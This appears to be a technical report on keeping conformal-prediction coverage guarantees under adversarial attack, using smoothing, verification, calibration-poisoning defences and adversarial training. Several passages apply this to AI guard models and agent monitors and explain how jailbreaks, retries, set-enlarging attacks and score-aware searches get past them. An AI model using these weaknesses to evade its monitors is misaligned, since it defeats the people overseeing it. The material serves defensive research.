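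The loss of coverage can be much larger for image classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage and then attacked the test images. Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, the attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.125 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly would move each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by about 0.002, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

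### Raising the threshold by a certified amount

Suppose the operator knows that no permitted alteration can raise any answer's score by more than *M*. Replacing the threshold *q̂* with *q̂* + *M* then restores the coverage guarantee. The clean input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the true answer scores at or below *q̂* on the clean input with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, it scores at or below *q̂* + *M* on the altered input and stays in the set. The operator doesn't need to see the clean input or know whether an attack took place.

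*M* is hard to find because a tiny change to a neural network's input can move a score from near 0 to near 1. Gendler and colleagues solved this with randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Their method is called randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP).

To see why averaging helps, let *p* be the average score around the clean input *x*, and let the attacker move the input by a distance δ. The operator knows only that the score lies between 0 and 1 and averages *p* around *x*. The worst possible score function is 1 on the side of a flat boundary where the move makes noisy copies relatively more common, and 0 on the other side. The boundary is at right angles to the move.

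Let Φ(*t*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *t*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. A share *p* of the noisy copies of *x* must fall beyond the boundary, which puts it at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x* in the direction of the move. (A negative distance means that *x* is already past it.) After the move, the share beyond the boundary is

$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

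No score function can do worse, so this is an upper limit on the average score around the altered input. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the average therefore gives a score that can rise by at most δ/σ:

$$\tilde S(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_v\,s(x+v,y)\bigr),\qquad \tilde S(\tilde x,y)\le\tilde S(x,y)+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, *M* is 0.5. If the ordinary threshold on the average score is 0.90, the new threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5) = Φ(1.78), or about 0.963. If the score is one minus the model's probability, this lowers the average probability an answer needs to enter the set from 10% to about 3.7%.

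The same calculation works for an alarm threshold, except that the attacker wants to lower the danger score. If a camera-based monitor has a threshold of 0.31 on its smoothed score, lowering the threshold to 0.16 keeps the limit on the miss rate valid for images altered by up to 0.125. But every safe image scoring between 0.16 and 0.31 then becomes a false alarm.

More noise makes δ/σ smaller but also makes the image harder to recognise. Gendler and colleagues set σ to twice δ, used networks trained on noisy images, and got small prediction sets on CIFAR-100. With these networks and the smoothed score, even the ordinary threshold covered 87% to 88% of attacked images. Most of the practical protection in these tests therefore came from the noise. The higher threshold added the last few percentage points of coverage and made the guarantee provable.

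### Correcting for sampling error

Nobody can average a network's score over all possible noise, so Gendler and colleagues estimated the average from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image. They left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is invalid without that bound.

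The threshold depends on every calibration score, so correcting it by bounding the error of each score requires all the bounds to hold at once. With 10,000 independent calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the estimate itself as the nonconformity score. Estimates made with fresh noise for each case are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration gives a valid threshold τ. Sampling error then matters only for the new case, where it enters once for the clean input and once for the altered one. Their method, RSCP+, keeps an answer if its estimated score *Ŝ* satisfies

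$$\hat S(\tilde x,y)-b\le\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\tau+b)+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\Bigr),\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where *N* is the number of noisy copies and β is the chance that each of the two error bounds fails. To allow for those failures, the operator calibrates for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β.

This correction can make the sets useless. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, *b* is 0.116. Adding that to a threshold of 0.90 gives 1.016, which is above the highest possible score of 1, so every answer enters the set. With 4,096 copies, *b* falls to 0.029, but the final limit on the estimated score is still just above 1. Yan and colleagues applied the correction to the original method, using 256 copies on CIFAR, and it returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

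Transforming the scores before smoothing them makes the prediction sets smaller. Each score becomes its rank among 500 held-out examples, and a steep S-shaped curve then pushes most ranks close to 0 or 1. Few scores remain near the threshold, so raising it adds few labels to the set. The average set on CIFAR-10 shrank from 10 labels to 2.3 with 256 noisy copies of each image, and to 1.8 with 4,096. On ImageNet, the transformation and a tighter error bound together reduced the average set from 1,000 labels to 59.

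### Verifying the network instead of sampling

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaces noise with network verification, which computes limits on a network's outputs over all permitted inputs. Interval bounds are the simplest version. The method, VRCP, has two variants. The first verifies each new input and compares each answer's lowest possible score with the ordinary threshold. The second verifies the calibration examples and computes the threshold from the highest possible score of each true answer. This variant needs no verification after deployment, but the operator has to recalibrate to change the permitted size of attack.

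Verification also works when the attack can change each pixel only by a limited amount, and when the prediction is a number. In one simulated game, a network predicted the total reward that a group of agents would collect. Small attacks on its input reduced the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 75%. Intervals from VRCP's second variant had 97% coverage but were about 65% longer.

The table shows average set sizes on image datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. Permitted changes are Euclidean distances.

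| Dataset (labels, permitted change) | Ordinary | RSCP+ with transformed scores | VRCP, verifying new inputs | VRCP, verifying calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10, 0.03) | 1.7 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100, 0.02) | 6.7 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200, 0.02) | 38.2 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.8 |

VRCP's sets are smaller than those of RSCP+, but the comparison may be unfair to smoothing, because Jeary and colleagues didn't train their networks on noisy images. Yan and colleagues did, and their sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.3 labels for a permitted change four times as large.

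The attacks in this experiment were also mild. Ordinary conformal prediction still covered 88% to 89% of the attacked images, only one or two points below the target. VRCP closed that gap by making the prediction sets roughly two to three times as large. Its coverage was 96% to 99%, far above the target, because it is designed to cover worse attacks than the researchers could find.

Verification took about half a second per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. For large networks, exact verification is infeasible and faster approximations give limits too loose to use. Guard models with billions of parameters are far larger than the small and medium-sized networks in these tests.

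### Getting more from each noisy copy

The smoothing bound above uses only the average score, which wastes information. If the average is 0.5 and δ/σ is 0.5, the bound allows the average to rise to Φ(0.5), or 0.69. But if every noisy copy scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the average can't rise above 0.6. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*) used the whole distribution of noisy scores to get a tighter bound. Their method, CAS, gave smaller sets than RSCP on every dataset they tried, sometimes by a factor of two or three. It also handles binary data, where the budget is the number of bits the adversary can flip. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each input.

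*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number of noisy copies needed to about 150 on CIFAR-10, whereas CAS's sets grew sharply with fewer than 2,000. Its method, BinCP, only counts how many noisy copies give an answer an acceptable score. Suppose an answer normally enters the set if at least 60% of copies give it an acceptable score. By the smoothing bound with δ/σ = 0.5, an attack can reduce a share of 60% to no less than 40%, so the operator lowers the requirement to 40%. The same calculation works for every input, while earlier methods need a separate bound for each calibration example or each new case. Counts also allow tighter error margins than averages.

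*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses only one noisy copy of each input. The operator adds random noise once to every calibration example and once to the new input. The noisy cases are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration limits the error rate, averaged over cases and noise. For any one input, an attack can raise the chance of an error from *e* to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) + δ/σ). This bound is concave in *e*, so it also holds for the average error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% under attack with δ/σ = 0.5, the operator calibrates for 3.7%.

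Stricter limits on the miss rate require more calibration data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% under the same attack means calibrating for about 0.24%, which takes roughly 420 unsafe examples instead of the 99 needed without an attack.

A monitor that draws new noise each time is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. The proof covers an attacker who chooses one alteration without knowing the noise. If a particular attack has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input makes the result less random, which reduces the benefit of retrying.

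Lipschitz-bounded networks need no noise because their design limits how fast any output can change with the input. If a score can't change by more than the size of the alteration, raising a threshold from 0.90 to 0.93 allows for an alteration of 0.03. The restriction lowers accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists results for ImageNet photographs altered by up to 0.14. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-bounded network with two billion parameters, gave correct, provably stable answers for 41% of photographs. Smoothing a much smaller ordinary network did so for 56%, but took 2,000 model runs per photograph instead of one.

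| Method | Basis of the certificate | Permitted changes | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | Average score under noise | Euclidean distance | 256 or more model runs |
| VRCP | Verified limits on the network's outputs | Euclidean distance, change per pixel and others | One verification, or one model run after verified calibration |
| CAS | Distribution of scores under noise | Euclidean distance, flipped bits | About 10,000 model runs |
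| BinCP | Share of noisy copies that accept an answer | Euclidean distance, flipped bits and others | About 150 model runs |
| One-sample method | Error rate under noise | Any change with a known smoothing bound | One model run |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Limit on the network's sensitivity | Usually Euclidean distance | One model run |

### Tampering with the calibration data

An attacker may instead alter the calibration set, for example by adding false labels. CAS also covers this attack. The operator assumes that at most *k* labels are false, considers every way of correcting up to *k* labels, and uses the most cautious threshold that results.

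Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 150 calibration images and a coverage target of 90%. One false label, chosen to do the most damage, reduced ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. The cautious threshold restored coverage to 90% and increased the average prediction set from 1.4 labels to 1.6.

A simple version for alarm thresholds uses only ranks. With 99 unsafe examples and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the threshold is the fifth smallest danger score. If an attacker may have replaced up to two of the examples, at least three of the five lowest genuine scores are still in the set. The third smallest score in the set therefore can't be higher than the correct threshold, and the operator can safely use it. If the attacker may have replaced five, no score in the set is safe to use, and the monitor has to flag everything.

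This protection works unchanged for guard models, because it limits the number of false examples rather than the distance between two inputs. Tampering with the inputs of calibration examples is harder to guard against, since the operator again needs a bound on how far each score can move. When CAS allowed for every calibration image to be altered by up to 0.12, the average set grew to 3.2 labels.

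### The budget is a poor fit for text

Certificates of this kind weaken quickly beyond their budget. The one-sample method with σ = 0.25, calibrated to guarantee 90% coverage for changes of up to 0.125, guarantees only 78% for changes of 0.25, 41% for 0.5 and 1% for 1.0. A change of 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR image shifts each pixel value by less than five of the 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Actual coverage may be higher, but there is no proof that it is.

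Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if we know only a classifier's answers under noise, normally distributed noise can certify only a Euclidean ball around the input. An operator could add noise to the numbers a language model uses to represent each word. But swapping one word for another usually changes these numbers far too much to stay within a small ball, and a paraphrase or translation changes nearly all of them.

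A certificate for text can instead count edits, with a budget for the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker may insert, delete or replace. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested one in their 2026 study, on a RoBERTa model that sorts news items into four topics. They also tested a substitute, ProxC, which covers only insertions and uses one model run to decide whether an answer is stable. They set it with conformal risk control so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are approved even though an attack has changed the answer. The table shows the share of news items whose answer each method certified.

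| Edits permitted | Full certificate | ProxC (insertions only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

A certificate that covers three edits could protect a guard model against tricks such as a misspelt keyword, but not against most jailbreaks, which add whole sentences or rewrite the request entirely. Sorting news by topic is also an easy case, because many words in an article indicate its topic, whereas the danger in a prompt may depend on one or two words.

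These methods also assume that the attacker starts from a clean input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples. This assumption suits a photograph of a defaced road sign. But someone attempting a jailbreak usually writes a new prompt, so there is no clean original for the guarantee to refer to. If the request is unlike those in the calibration set, the attacker has caused a distribution shift before altering anything.

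### Calibrating on sampled attacks

An operator who can't describe the permitted changes as a distance but can generate examples of them can instead calibrate on altered examples. Li tested this on language models that read a description of a network connection and label it as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. An intruder can alter some features of the connection, such as the number of packets sent, but not others. In the calibration examples, Li randomly altered the features an intruder can control, then computed the threshold as usual. If real alterations come from the same distribution as the random ones, the calibration examples and new cases are exchangeable again, and the ordinary guarantee holds.

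The table shows coverage on altered traffic for a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B model, with a target of 95%. The middle column shows coverage when clean calibration examples are weighted by estimated density ratios.

| Dataset | Clean calibration | Clean calibration with weights | Calibration on altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
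| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Weighting failed because the altered traffic was too easy to tell from the clean traffic, which is much the same reason it failed in Leong's tests on safety classifiers.

Calibrating on altered traffic restored overall coverage in every test, but the sets were useful only on HIKARI-2021, where they contained about one label each. On CIC-IDS-2018, the average set contained 4.2 of the five possible labels. Returning all five labels 95% of the time and none otherwise, without using a model, would average 4.75. The alterations had destroyed most of the model's ability to rank the labels, which changing the threshold cannot restore. Coverage for one rare type of attack in HIKARI-2021 was only 48% until Li computed a separate threshold for each label.

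Li then tested an intruder who adapts to the model. For each connection in CIC-IDS-2018, the intruder tried 20 random alterations and kept the one where the model gave the true label the lowest probability. Coverage fell from about 95% to 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to 76–79% for Qwen3-8B. When the intruder chose alterations with a different classifier, coverage stayed close to the target, so the drop came from access to the model's own scores.

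Calibrating on the results of the 20-try search would restore the guarantee only against attackers who search no harder than that. The test probably understates what a determined attacker could do, since it used neither the model's gradients nor the alarm threshold. Keeping the scores secret should help, although attackers can still infer something about them from what the monitor blocks.

### Using only what the attacker can't change

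Li also describes a guarantee that holds however well the attacker searches. If the model uses only features that the attacker can't change, an attack doesn't alter the model's input, so the score and the prediction set stay the same. This means excluding both the features that the attacker controls directly and any that depend on them, such as the packet rate, which changes with the number of packets. Li found the dependent features by randomly changing the controllable ones and checking which other features changed.

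On RT-IoT2022, five features remained. Li trained three language models on these features alone and ran the 20-try attack on each. No attempt changed the models' input, so coverage and accuracy were the same with and without the attack. Models that read all the features had coverage between 0% and 0.6% under the same attack. On clean traffic, the restricted models were 7 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted models, which were right more than 99% of the time. When Li removed only the directly controlled features from one model, the attack reduced its coverage by 0.5 to 1 point.

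The guarantee depends on having a correct list of features that an attacker can't change. The five that remained include the connection's duration and the number of reply packets. A real intruder could probably influence both, by sending data more slowly or making requests that produce different replies. The random checks could also have missed a dependence that appears only under unusual changes.

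Nearly everything a chatbot's guard model reads is text that the attacker wrote. The operator's own records, such as the age of an account, are harder to alter but are little help in judging whether a particular prompt is dangerous. Monitors for AI agents are in a somewhat better position when the attack is hidden in a web page or document, because text there can't change the user's original instructions or the operator's permissions. A rule based only on these, such as a ban on payments to new recipients, holds whatever the page contains. But to judge whether a permitted action is harmful, the monitor has to read the action itself, which the page may have influenced.

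## Does adversarial training improve conformal prediction under attack?

Adversarial training can make prediction sets much smaller when an adversary alters the inputs, but the coverage guarantee still has to come from calibrating the finished model. The evidence so far is from image classifiers.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested calibration alone, using classifiers without adversarial training. They attacked the calibration and test images in the same way and aimed for 90% coverage. Their main attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Coverage held, but the prediction sets contained nearly all 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, the same classifiers' sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 classes, respectively. The attack had ruined the classifiers' ranking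 of the classes, so only very large sets could reach 90% coverage.

### Set size as an escalation rate

When a monitor's prediction set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", the operator would send the case to a person or a stronger model. If no set is empty, the average set size is 1 plus the share of cases escalated, so an average of 1.3 means the operator escalates 30% of cases.

Suppose a guard model is right on a share *a* of attacked prompts, and its confidence doesn't help to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If it escalates a share *e*, its coverage is *e* + (1 − *e*)*a*. For 90% coverage it must therefore escalate

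$$e=\frac{0.9-a}{1-a}.$$

If an attack reduces a model's accuracy to chance (*a* = 0.5), the model has to escalate 80% of attacked prompts. If adversarial training raises its accuracy on those prompts to 80%, the share falls to 50%. A more informative confidence score would lower it further.

An attacker may also deliberately enlarge the prediction sets. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that an attack can make the sets much larger while leaving coverage intact. Against a monitor, this would flood reviewers with undecided cases.

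### Calibrating on attacked examples

As in any split conformal method, the final calibration examples must be separate from the training data. This matters even more under attack, because a network can then do much better on its training examples than on new ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a network classified about 45% of attacked training images correctly, while a similar network got only 28% of attacked test images right.

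The calibration examples must also be exchangeable with new cases. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* that this is possible if both sets are unaltered, if the same attack has altered both, or if it has altered a random share of both. The last option gives attacked cases little protection if they are rare, because marginal coverage can hold even when the monitor is wrong on all of them.

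As the intrusion-detection study showed, calibrating on attacked examples guarantees coverage only for attacks like those in the calibration set. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of a mismatch in attack strength by varying the size of the attack separately for training, calibration and testing. They used a single-step search for every attack.

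For small attacks, coverage changes roughly in proportion to the mismatch. Let *G* be how fast the attack lowers the true class's probability as its size ε grows, and let *g* be the density of cases near the threshold. Then

$$\text{coverage}\approx 1-\alpha+gG\,(\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}).$$

Coverage stays within β of the target if the two attack sizes differ by no more than β/(*gG*). (The range in Qian and Xing's theorem is half as wide, apparently because the proof counts this difference twice.) Calibrating on a stronger attack moves the range upwards but doesn't necessarily widen it.

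The measurements are mostly consistent with this. A vision transformer was trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 4/255. After calibration at 8/255, its coverage was within 2 percentage points of 90% for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. After calibration at 16/255, its coverage was within the same margin for test attacks from 14/255 to 20/255.

Training affects the width of the range, because a network that reacts less to alterations has a smaller *G*. One test used a ResNet, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-100, with calibration at 8/255. Without adversarial training, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target only from 7/255 to 9/255. With adversarial training at 8/255, coverage stayed that close from 6/255 to 14/255, the strongest attack in the test. Adversarial training can therefore make coverage less sensitive to a wrong guess about the attack, but doesn't guarantee this.

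One result contradicts the formula: a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 12/255 and calibrated at 8/255 had 90% coverage against attacks of 8/255, but only 70.7% against attacks of 2/255. This is probably because the single-step search uses the correct label to choose its alteration, so the network can learn to predict the label from the alteration, and a weaker attack makes that pattern fainter. Calibrating on a strong attack is therefore not always cautious, and an operator should also check coverage on weakly altered and unaltered inputs.

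### Training for smaller sets

Better accuracy under attack doesn't ensure smaller prediction sets. Accuracy depends only on how often the true class ranks first, while set size depends on how the network spreads probability over all the classes. Liu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified examples. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, MART had higher accuracy on all four datasets but also larger sets. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, MART raised accuracy from 43.4% to 44.6% but increased the average set size from 23.7 classes to 28.9.

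Their own method, uncertainty-reducing adversarial training, changes the training loss in two ways, which can be used separately or together. One adds 0.3 times the entropy of the network's probabilities on attacked images, which pushes the network to concentrate its probability on a few classes. The other gives each image a weight that depends on how highly the network ranks the true class. Let *r* be the number of classes ranked above the true one, divided by the total number of classes. In one version, the weight is

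$$1+6.24\,r^{0.1}(1-r)^4.$$

With 100 classes, an image has a weight of 1 if its true class ranks first, 4.8 if it ranks second and 1.4 if it ranks 51st. Training therefore concentrates on near misses, which are common and which the network can realistically improve. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the hardest images, the average prediction set on CIFAR-100 grew from 23.8 classes to 27.2. They also proved that a rank-weighted loss gives an upper limit on the average set size, but the limit includes constants that depend on the network, so lowering the loss does not necessarily shrink the sets.

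Under AutoAttack, rank weighting reduced the average prediction set from 14.3 to 11.6 classes on CIFAR-100 and from 23.7 to 18.5 on Caltech-256, with coverage still above 90%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Against a 100-step search, it reduced the average CIFAR-100 set only from 23.8 to 22.6 classes. On Caltech-256, the benefit disappeared when the attack was twice as large as in training, with sets averaging 142 classes with the weighting and 137 without it.

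The entropy penalty raises confidence on altered images, whereas the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues lowers it. Conformal calibration can correct for overconfidence when it sets the threshold, but an operator shouldn't read the raw confidence of a network trained with the penalty as a probability.

### Training against an attack on set size

Bao and colleagues train a network against an attack that tries to make its prediction sets as large as possible. Set size is a whole number, so a tiny change to an image usually leaves it the same, and a search has no direction to follow. They therefore replace it with a smooth count. If *f*ₖ is the network's score for class *k*, τ is the threshold for entering the set and *T* controls the smoothness, the count is

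$$M_T=\sum_{k}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_k-\tau)/T}}.$$

A class scoring far above the threshold adds almost 1 to the smooth count, and a class scoring far below it adds almost 0. Suppose four classes score 5, 2.1, 1.9 and −3, and the threshold is 2. The set contains two classes, and with *T* = 1 the smooth count is 1.96. Raising the third score from 1.9 to 1.95 leaves the set unchanged but raises the smooth count to 1.97, which gives the search a measure of progress. As *T* approaches zero, the smooth count approaches the actual number of classes in the set.

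The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's threshold, because the attack uses the true class's score as τ. It therefore searches for changes to the input that raise the scores of as many wrong classes as possible towards or above that score.

The defence splits each training batch in two, using one part to set a temporary threshold and attacking the images in the other. The network trains on the attacked images to keep the true class in the prediction set and the wrong classes out. The temporary thresholds only guide training, so the final calibration is still needed.

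The table shows average set sizes when this attack altered both the calibration and test images by up to 8/255. Coverage was between 89% and 91.3%. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 4.5 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
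| TRADES | 4.0 | 32.3 | 44.1 |
| MART | 5.4 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| Training against the set-size attack | 3.1 | 32.1 | 27.6 |

The advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the new method only matched TRADES, and TRADES had slightly smaller prediction sets against an ordinary ten-step attack. On mini-ImageNet, MART had smaller sets than the new method on unaltered images and against several other attacks.

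The standard training in this comparison was also weak. Its network classified only 48% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Liu and colleagues' standard training reached 90%, starting from a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet. The resulting network's prediction sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.1 classes against a 100-step search, slightly fewer than the 3.2 that Bao and colleagues' new method averaged against a 40-step search of the same size. The networks and nonconformity scores differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a better starting point may help as much as the new training objective.

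### Why the studies seem to disagree

Cresswell cites Liu and colleagues' work as evidence that adversarial training enlarges prediction sets, even on unaltered images, while Qian and Xing conclude that it shrinks them. In the CIFAR-100 results, the direction of the effect depends on the baseline and on whether the test images are attacked.

| Study | Change in training | Test images | Average set before | Average set after |
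|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None to standard adversarial | Unaltered | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | None to standard adversarial | 100-step search | Nearly 100 | 23.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard adversarial to TRADES | 100-step search | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard adversarial to TRADES | AutoAttack | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Bao and colleagues | Standard adversarial to set-size training | Set-size attack | 39.2 | 32.1 |
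| Qian and Xing (transformer) | None to single-step adversarial | Single-step search | 70.5 | 4.9 |

Compared with an undefended network, adversarial training made the prediction sets much smaller on attacked images and larger on unaltered ones. The better type of adversarial training can differ between comparisons, even for the same pair of methods. AutoAttack caused more errors than the 100-step search but produced smaller sets. An attack needs to raise only one wrong class above the true one to cause an error, so the true class can remain near the top of the ranking. Set sizes under attacks designed to cause errors may therefore understate how large an attacker could make the sets by targeting their size.

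The drop in prediction set size from 70.5 classes to 4.9 probably overstates the benefit. Qian and Xing used the single-step search for training, calibration and testing, so a network that had learned to predict labels from the alterations would look robust throughout. A multi-step search might produce much larger sets. Their ResNet's sets shrank less in the same test, from 78 classes to 49.

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, adversarial training at 8/255 increased the ResNet's average prediction set from 166 classes to 187. But a network with random scores would average 180 at 90% coverage, so the ResNet's sets were useless with or without adversarial training, and the increase means little.

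The result on unaltered images also overstates how well the undefended network would do in a monitor that has to withstand attacks. Its average of 2.4 classes almost certainly relies on a threshold calibrated on unaltered images. An operator can't tell which inputs an attacker has altered, so the monitor has to use the same threshold for all of them. Qian and Xing calibrated transformers on CIFAR-100 images with attacks of 8/255, then tested them on images altered by only 2/255. The undefended network's sets still averaged 70 classes, compared with 16 for a network trained on attacks of 4/255, and both had coverage above 90%. If an operator calibrates a guard model on attacked prompts, adversarial training could therefore reduce escalations of ordinary prompts as well.
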